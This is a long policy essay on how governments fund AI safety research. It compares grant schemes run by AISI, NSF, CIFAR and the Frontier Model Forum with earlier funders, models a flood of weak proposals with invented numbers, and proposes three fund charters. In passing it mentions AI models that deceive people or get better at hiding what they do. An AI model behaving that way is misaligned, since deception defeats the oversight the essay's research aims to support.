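Nobody can yet say whether these grants have made AI systems safer. AISI announced the Alignment Project's awards in February 2026, and its Systemic Safety projects were still running that spring. CIFAR's first grants lasted only a year, which is long enough to write a few papers but rarely long enough to see whether anyone uses them. The shorter projects in NSF's first round run for up to three years and should finish around the end of 2026. Their leaders must send NSF a final report and a public summary within 120 days of finishing, so 2027 should bring the first complete set of results from any of these schemes.

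The Alignment Project received more than 13 applications for each grant, which shows that many researchers want to do this work. It could probably have spent more without funding every weak proposal. Funding the 41 unsuccessful shortlisted teams at the average grant size would have cost about £18 million. Reviewers had some reason to reject those teams, but had already chosen them over about seven-eighths of applicants.

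Those 41 teams would also make a useful comparison group, because they passed the same first stage as the winners and could get the same help with their proposals. AISI could follow both groups for several years and see who kept working on alignment, what they found and whether any developer used it. With only 101 teams in total, the comparison would detect a large effect but could easily miss a modest one.

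## What the histories imply for a public AI safety fund

Governments have so far paid for AI safety research mainly through small, temporary calls. Several writers want something larger or more lasting, and they mostly take defence agencies, science agencies or regulators as their models.

### Which agencies the proposals copy

*Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), a Federation of American Scientists memo, proposes common research priorities across the American government. The White House science office and NSF would list them in the national AI research plan, and agencies, national laboratories and companies would all work from that list. The priorities would include understanding why AI systems develop unexpected abilities, protecting models and chips from theft, and managing large numbers of AI agents that act on their own. Each year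 the two offices would survey progress and name the most pressing problems.

Kraprayoon expects companies to fix failures that lose them customers, such as a chatbot that gives bad service. They have less reason to fund expensive research on how abilities emerge, or on accidents involving many AI agents, where liability may be unclear. A common list could help agencies notice such gaps. It might also have stopped NSF's first safety programme from spending so much on robots and vehicles. But if the list is wrong, every agency that follows it will make the same mistake.

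The memo suggests that agencies could start by moving 5 to 10 percent of their existing AI research money. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that total federal research funding is due to fall in 2027, so other AI researchers would lose grants and have a strong reason to relabel their work as safety research.

The Institute for Progress makes 23 recommendations on the automation of AI research, on subjects from transparency to export controls. Several concern how companies or countries that don't trust each other could check what each other's AI chips are doing without revealing secrets. The institute wants DARPA to build prototypes, as it did in Project Vela, which developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 nuclear test ban. NSF would fund the underlying science, perhaps through X-Labs. A consortium of government,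 industry and charities would decide what needs to be verified and by when, then work out which technologies that requires. That would be a plan in the full sense. Vela is a good precedent because its researchers also had something definite to detect and a government that needed the answer.

A Bloomberg columnist writing in Mint takes the International Atomic Energy Agency and the US Federal Aviation Administration as models for AISI. Both agencies inspect and regulate, so they are better models for a public testing agency than for a research fund.

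Proposed American legislation listed in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, would have the National Academy of Sciences run a grant programme for safe AI. The Academy would first draw up guiding principles with industry, government and universities, and invite public comment. Truman might have objected that the Academy's members are the kind of people who apply for grants.

Canada has already built a mixed design. Tech Policy Press' *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch* describes two research streams, one run by CIFAR and the other by the National Research Council. According to CIFAR, researchers propose the projects in its stream, but the projects must support priorities the safety institute has identified. Before the launch, Cass-Beggs (2024) argued in *A Welcome Voice for Canada on the Future of AI* that the institute needed a clear mandate and an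 agile structure.

None of these proposals uses an arts council as a model, although the Canada Council is probably the clearest example of a funder that started with a broad purpose and no plan.

### Independence from companies, and from governments

Independence is the best argument for public money. Much of the private money for AI safety comes from AI companies or from people whose wealth depends on them, and it's hard to keep such donors at a distance. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* describes a fund that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported together with several philanthropists. The Meridian Institute, an outside body, ran it at first. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum, the companies' own association, took over. This didn't require anyone to behave badly, but it left researchers applying to an association of the companies whose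 models they might criticise.

At least one AI company also sees a need for outside researchers. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that today's main methods may stop working as AI advances, so the field needs people pursuing ideas unrelated to any one company's plans.

Another argument assumes that public money is coming anyway. *AI safety orgs should apply for government grants*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, says that philanthropy can't pay for all the work the field could do. It also predicts that governments will spend much more without knowing what to fund, so harmful or irrelevant organisations will get a lot of the money by default. This is a good reason for competent groups to apply, but it also implies that a badly designed fund could do harm.

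When NSF was considering funding AI safety, Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that its involvement would probably make the world worse. He thought the field already had plenty of money and too few capable people to spend it on, and said people had had bad experiences with government-funded research. His point about money is weaker now that more researchers want grants. But Resolution, the non-profit with the $160 million grant, says private safety funding is growing, so a public fund should look for work that private donors neglect.

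Public money also makes a fund dependent on the government. Bloomfield argues in *Republic of Science Grants* that American grantmakers used their authority to govern researchers and universities long before the Trump administration did so more aggressively. President Trump has called fears about AI's risks a hoax, according to Mint. His 2025 order requires grants to advance his priorities where applicable. An American safety fund under those rules might be unable to support the research it was set up for.

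Congress may be friendlier. After the Democrats' large gains in the 2026 elections, Wiblin suggested in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that money for the federal AI testing centre go into spending bills that a president can't easily veto. That could work for a research fund too, but the fund would have to secure its money again every year.

Critics on the two forums worry more specifically that a sudden, large government offer of money for alignment research would attract researchers with loosely related projects, and that most of the field would soon be doing safety research in name only. Those researchers would then review papers and grant applications, and favor work like their own. In medicine, clinical trials eventually expose a useless drug, but nobody has an equally good test for whether an alignment method will still work in a much more capable system.

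Others reply that machine learning is a huge field that gets a lot of public money and still makes progress, because experiments quickly show what works. Some safety research, such as the study of a model's internal workings, gets quick feedback too. The critics answer that researchers would crowd into those subjects and neglect failures that are dangerous because tests don't reveal them. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how much easily tested work will help with failures that nobody can yet test for.

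### An invented example

An example with made-up numbers shows how such a flood could happen. Suppose a fund receives 200 proposals, of which 40 are useful, meaning they would help make AI systems safer. Its panel passes 70 percent of the useful proposals and 20 percent of the others, which gives 28 useful proposals and 32 others. The fund has money for 60 grants, so it funds them all, and nearly half are useful.

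The subject then becomes fashionable and 800 more proposals arrive, none of them useful. The panel judges as well as before. It passes the same 28 useful proposals, along with 192 that are not useful. If the fund draws 60 grants at random from these 220, only about 8 will be useful.

So the critics are right that a field can fill with poor work even if its reviewers don't get worse. But in this example, the applications multiplied while the budget stayed the same. If the government had paid for all 220 grants, the 28 useful projects would have gone ahead at nearly four times the cost. That would have wasted a lot of money, but it wouldn't have crowded out any useful work.

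The result also depends on who the newcomers are, how the fund words its call and how strict the panel is.

| Invented case | Useful proposals | Other proposals | Useful ones passed | Others passed | Useful grants out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pool | 40 | 160 | 28 | 32 | 28 |
| 800 newcomers, none useful | 40 | 960 | 28 | 192 | 8 |
| 800 newcomers, one in ten useful | 120 | 880 | 84 | 176 | 19 |
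| 800 newcomers, one in five useful | 200 | 800 | 140 | 160 | 28 |
| No useful newcomers, but a targeted call screens out most of them | 36 | 264 | 25 | 53 | 19 |
| The same call also screens out half the useful work | 20 | 264 | 14 | 53 | 13 |
| No useful newcomers, but the panel passes only 5 percent of other proposals | 40 | 960 | 28 | 48 | 22 |

The number of useful grants returns to 28 only if the newcomers are as good as the original applicants. But even if only one in ten of the newcomers' proposals is useful, the panel passes 84 useful proposals, three times as many as before, so a larger budget could buy much more useful research. Myers's estimates suggest that scientists who already work close to the subject will respond first, and they may not be the people needed.

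A targeted call, like the one from CIFAR (2025) for projects led by social scientists and humanities scholars, helps because staff can reject unsuitable proposals before the panel sees them. But a narrow call may also exclude good ideas. In the worse of the two targeted cases, 20 useful proposals, possibly the most original ones, never reach the panel, though the fund still does better than it would with no screening.

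When most proposals are poor, rejecting bad work also helps more than recognising good work. If the panel passed 90 percent of useful proposals instead of 70 percent, and still passed 20 percent of the rest, the number of useful grants would rise only from 8 to 9. The medical studies suggest that panels are fairly good at removing weak proposals. In AI safety, though, a poor proposal may describe a competent experiment that has little to do with safety, which is harder to spot.

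The outcome is worst if the fund recruits its next reviewers from its grantees. After the flood, about 52 of the 60 grantees would have projects that weren't useful. If these reviewers passed 50 percent of useful proposals and 30 percent of the others, only about 4 of the next 60 grants would be useful. This assumes that people who do useless work are bad at recognising useful work, which is plausible but not certain. A fund can reduce the risk by recruiting most of its reviewers elsewhere.

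### A small pool of reviewers, many with ties to companies

Finding those reviewers will be hard. The Institute for Progress estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on verifying how others use AI chips. Suppose 30 of them apply for grants or work with someone who does, and the fund receives 15 proposals that need three reviews each. The other 20 could easily write the 45 reviews, but most would know the applicants and might apply for grants the next year.

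The Special Virus Cancer Program had the same problem, and NCI responded by bringing in more scientists from outside NIH. An AI safety fund could borrow reviewers from computer security, statistics or mainstream machine learning. But the virus programme's outside reviewers presumably all agreed that cancer was a serious problem, whereas some machine-learning researchers doubt the dangers that safety researchers worry about, and others work for AI companies or hope to.

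People also move between companies and government. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, now leads international affairs at Anthropic (Reid, 2026, *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic*). Some of AISI's technical staff came from the companies whose models it tests. A fund that banned all such people would be independent, but it would struggle to learn what they know.

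The virus programme is a limited guide to this kind of conflict. Its contractors wanted more contracts, so NCI could do a lot to limit the conflict by keeping them from judging one another. An AI company may care more about which questions researchers ask about its products, and it can influence those without applying for a grant. Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* reports that Canada's programme planned to choose questions relevant to industry and expected its results to be useful to Canadian AI companies. Most such questions will be good, but a study that found a popular product unsafe might be very useful to the public and unwelcome to its maker.

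### Disagreement over what counts as progress

AI safety research can be harder to judge than energy research or poetry. RANN could test whether a solar heating system warmed a building, and ARPA-E could measure the cost of a battery. Artists disagree about quality, but a jury can at least read the poems it is judging. An alignment researcher may show that a method prevents today's models from deceiving people and still not know whether it would work on a model better at hiding what it is doing.

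Resolution argues that researchers now have more ways to check theoretical work against the truth than to check experimental work that tries to raise a score. This is partly convincing, because other people can check a proof. But they may not be able to check whether the proof's assumptions describe a real AI system, so a fund that rewarded only proofs could end up with correct theorems that don't apply to real systems.

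Part of the field could use contests instead. The Institute for Progress proposes giving several teams a small cluster of AI chips each and having them make mock agreements about how to use it. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement without getting caught, or for proving that a rival had broken one. Such a contest would show which methods survive determined cheating by the teams taking part. It would work because the teams can agree on what counts as cheating. Nobody can yet write similar rules for judging whether a model has good intentions.

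The fund could judge research on verification and computer security by milestones, and theory by expert opinion and later use. Applying one measure to everything would favour subjects that are easy to measure, as the critics fear.

### Models that change during a grant

AI cyber capabilities are doubling roughly every five months, according to the Institute for Progress. If that continued, they would double about seven times during a three-year grant. A student who started by studying one model might finish after most people had stopped using it.

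RANN's priorities also changed quickly, but mostly because politicians moved the money. In AI, the subject of the research is itself changing, so protecting the fund from politicians won't keep its priorities from changing. DARPA's managers, who can change a project midway, offer a better model. Kraprayoon suggests quick small grants and notes that more than 10 percent of the projects in an earlier NSF scheme were linked to transformative results. Without the same figure for ordinary grants, we can't say how much the speed helped.

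AI may also change who does the research. The Institute for Progress reports that Anthropic's models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97 percent, while two human researchers with roughly the same amount of time improved it by 23 percent. The experiment covered a single problem and was run by the company that makes the models. If the result holds more widely, a fund should expect to spend less on salaries and more on computing, and should not commit to a fixed split between them for ten years.

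### Computing power and access to models

Computing on that scale is expensive. The Institute for Progress estimates that a single advanced AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an ideal cluster for testing verification technology costs tens of millions. An average Alignment Project grant might buy one or two servers and leave little to pay the people who would use them. According to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*, Anthropic's operating expenses exceeded $12 billion last year, more than 300 times the size of the whole Alignment Project.

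A fund can't match that, but it can buy equipment for its grantees to share, much as NCI supplied standard viruses and clean cells. It can't count on supplying the most advanced AI models in the same way. NCI could order cells from any competent laboratory, but each of these models belongs to one company, which can refuse access or withdraw it later. Fist, Khan and colleagues say in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that much of the best information about automated AI research also stays inside the companies.

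Kraprayoon proposes that companies give a public consortium access to models and computing credits. In return, government-funded researchers would work on the companies' deployment problems, and the companies would see security improvements early and could use the results commercially. Companies would probably accept this deal, but it would pull researchers towards problems the companies already have a reason to solve. A fund could negotiate access separately, before it chooses projects, so that no company knows which studies it is helping. Parliament or Congress could also require companies to provide access, but would have to pass a law to do so in addition to creating the fund.

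Lack of access to unreleased models doesn't hold back all safety research equally. Economists and mathematicians can do a lot without it, and OpenAI accepts that companies have no particular advantage in many kinds of useful research. A fund with little computing power could start by supporting that work.

### Research that also speeds up AI

A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may prevent accidents, but it also makes the model more useful, so companies may deploy it sooner and in riskier places. Some opponents of public funding think the added risk could outweigh the benefits.

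NIH's history is a misleading guide for an AI safety fund. When a cancer grant led to a drug for another disease, the public gained an extra benefit. In AI safety, a similar spillover could speed the development of systems that nobody can control. Gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter viruses in ways that may make them more dangerous, is a closer comparison. Governments have paid for it partly to prepare for epidemics, and critics fear it could cause one. But a published training method is harder to contain than a virus in a laboratory, because people anywhere can use it within days.

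NSF dealt with a small part of this problem by excluding projects that would improve safety only by making a system more accurate. A fund could also ask applicants who would benefit from their results and whether they should share some details only with selected researchers. But secrecy makes it harder for scientists to coordinate, because, as Polanyi described, they do so by reading what others have found. It would probably make sense to publish most work openly and reserve closer review for projects whose results could directly speed up AI development.

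### Three possible charters

The three charters below apply the histories to these problems. Their numbers are illustrative.

| | Broad purpose, open calls | Published priorities, targeted calls | Mixed fund, programme managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointments | The minister picks a board from an independent shortlist, for staggered six-year terms, and can dismiss members only for misconduct or incapacity | The minister appoints a board that includes likely users, such as hospital and power-grid operators; the board hires the chief executive | An independent board hires a director, who hires managers for four years without renewal |
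| Budget term | Ten years, with freedom to spend early | Five years, with a fifth of the money left unassigned | Seven years, with 40 percent for open calls and 60 percent for managed programmes |
| Review | Panels reject weak proposals and pick a few outstanding ones; a lottery decides between the rest | One panel judges quality, then another judges relevance | Experts score proposals; a manager can overrule them in writing if a second official agrees |
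| Conflict rules | The fund takes no company money, and nobody reviews in a round in which they or a close colleague has applied | Companies can comment publicly on priorities and give up to 20 percent of the money, but can't score proposals | Managers sell their AI shares, stay out of decisions about recent employers, and wait a year before joining an AI company or a grantee |
| Evaluation | Outsiders compare winners with narrow losers after five and ten years | Outsiders check whether winners changed subject and whether users adopted their results | The fund publishes milestones and cancellations, and funds a few rejected proposals at random for comparison |

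The broad fund is the best protected against a minister who wants to block awkward research. It could also support ideas that no official would put on a list, which matters if today's methods turn out to be wrong. The White House says success for American science policy should mean that in ten years researchers are free to pursue vital questions they couldn't pursue before. A broad fund would do well by that standard, although giving researchers more freedom doesn't necessarily make anyone safer.

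The fund's main weakness is that it could attract a flood of loosely related proposals, as in the invented example. A lottery makes this worse if panels can't first remove work that is about safety only in name, so the fund should require applicants to explain how their results would reduce a serious harm. The fund would also struggle to notice when nobody was working on an essential problem. An endowment like the one the Canada Council started with could help protect the fund, but at a 4 percent return, £500 million would provide only £20 million a year, enough for about 44 grants of the Alignment Project's average size. It would also save most of the money for later, even though the most important decisions about AI may come in the next few years.

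If a public fund published its priorities, voters could see what the money was for and object to it, and researchers from other fields would know where to start. Open Philanthropy, a private funder, has already done this in *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which explained how AI might cause serious harm, described the research areas the funder wanted to support and suggested projects. A public fund could publish a similar list every two years, after inviting comments, and keep its promises to existing grantees when the list changed.

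The list can be wrong, and a hostile minister could remove its most important subject with one edit. The charter could require the minister to give Parliament reasons for any change. Applicants would still describe old work in new language, so the relevance panel would need people who can tell whether the work is useful or just fashionably worded. The fund would also have to open its calls when it promised to, which AISI failed to do with the Alignment Project's second round.

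The mixed fund is best suited to fast-changing models and shared equipment. A manager could buy computing for ten teams at once, stop a project that a new model had made pointless, and pay someone to fill a gap in the research. The open calls would still fund ideas that no manager liked. Kraprayoon suggests finding managers by recruiting researchers for fixed terms to run small, quick grants and promoting those who do it well. The whole scheme, including fellowships for students and postdocs, would cost about $40 million a year.

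But this fund would give a few people a lot of power in a field where most of the experts know one another. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges similar worries about X-Labs, whose independence makes some people fear for public accountability. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would help, but they would also put off good candidates, many of whom could earn far more at a company and would have to wait a year before taking a job there. When a managed programme runs over budget, its director will be tempted to take money from the open calls, so the charter should let only the board move that money.
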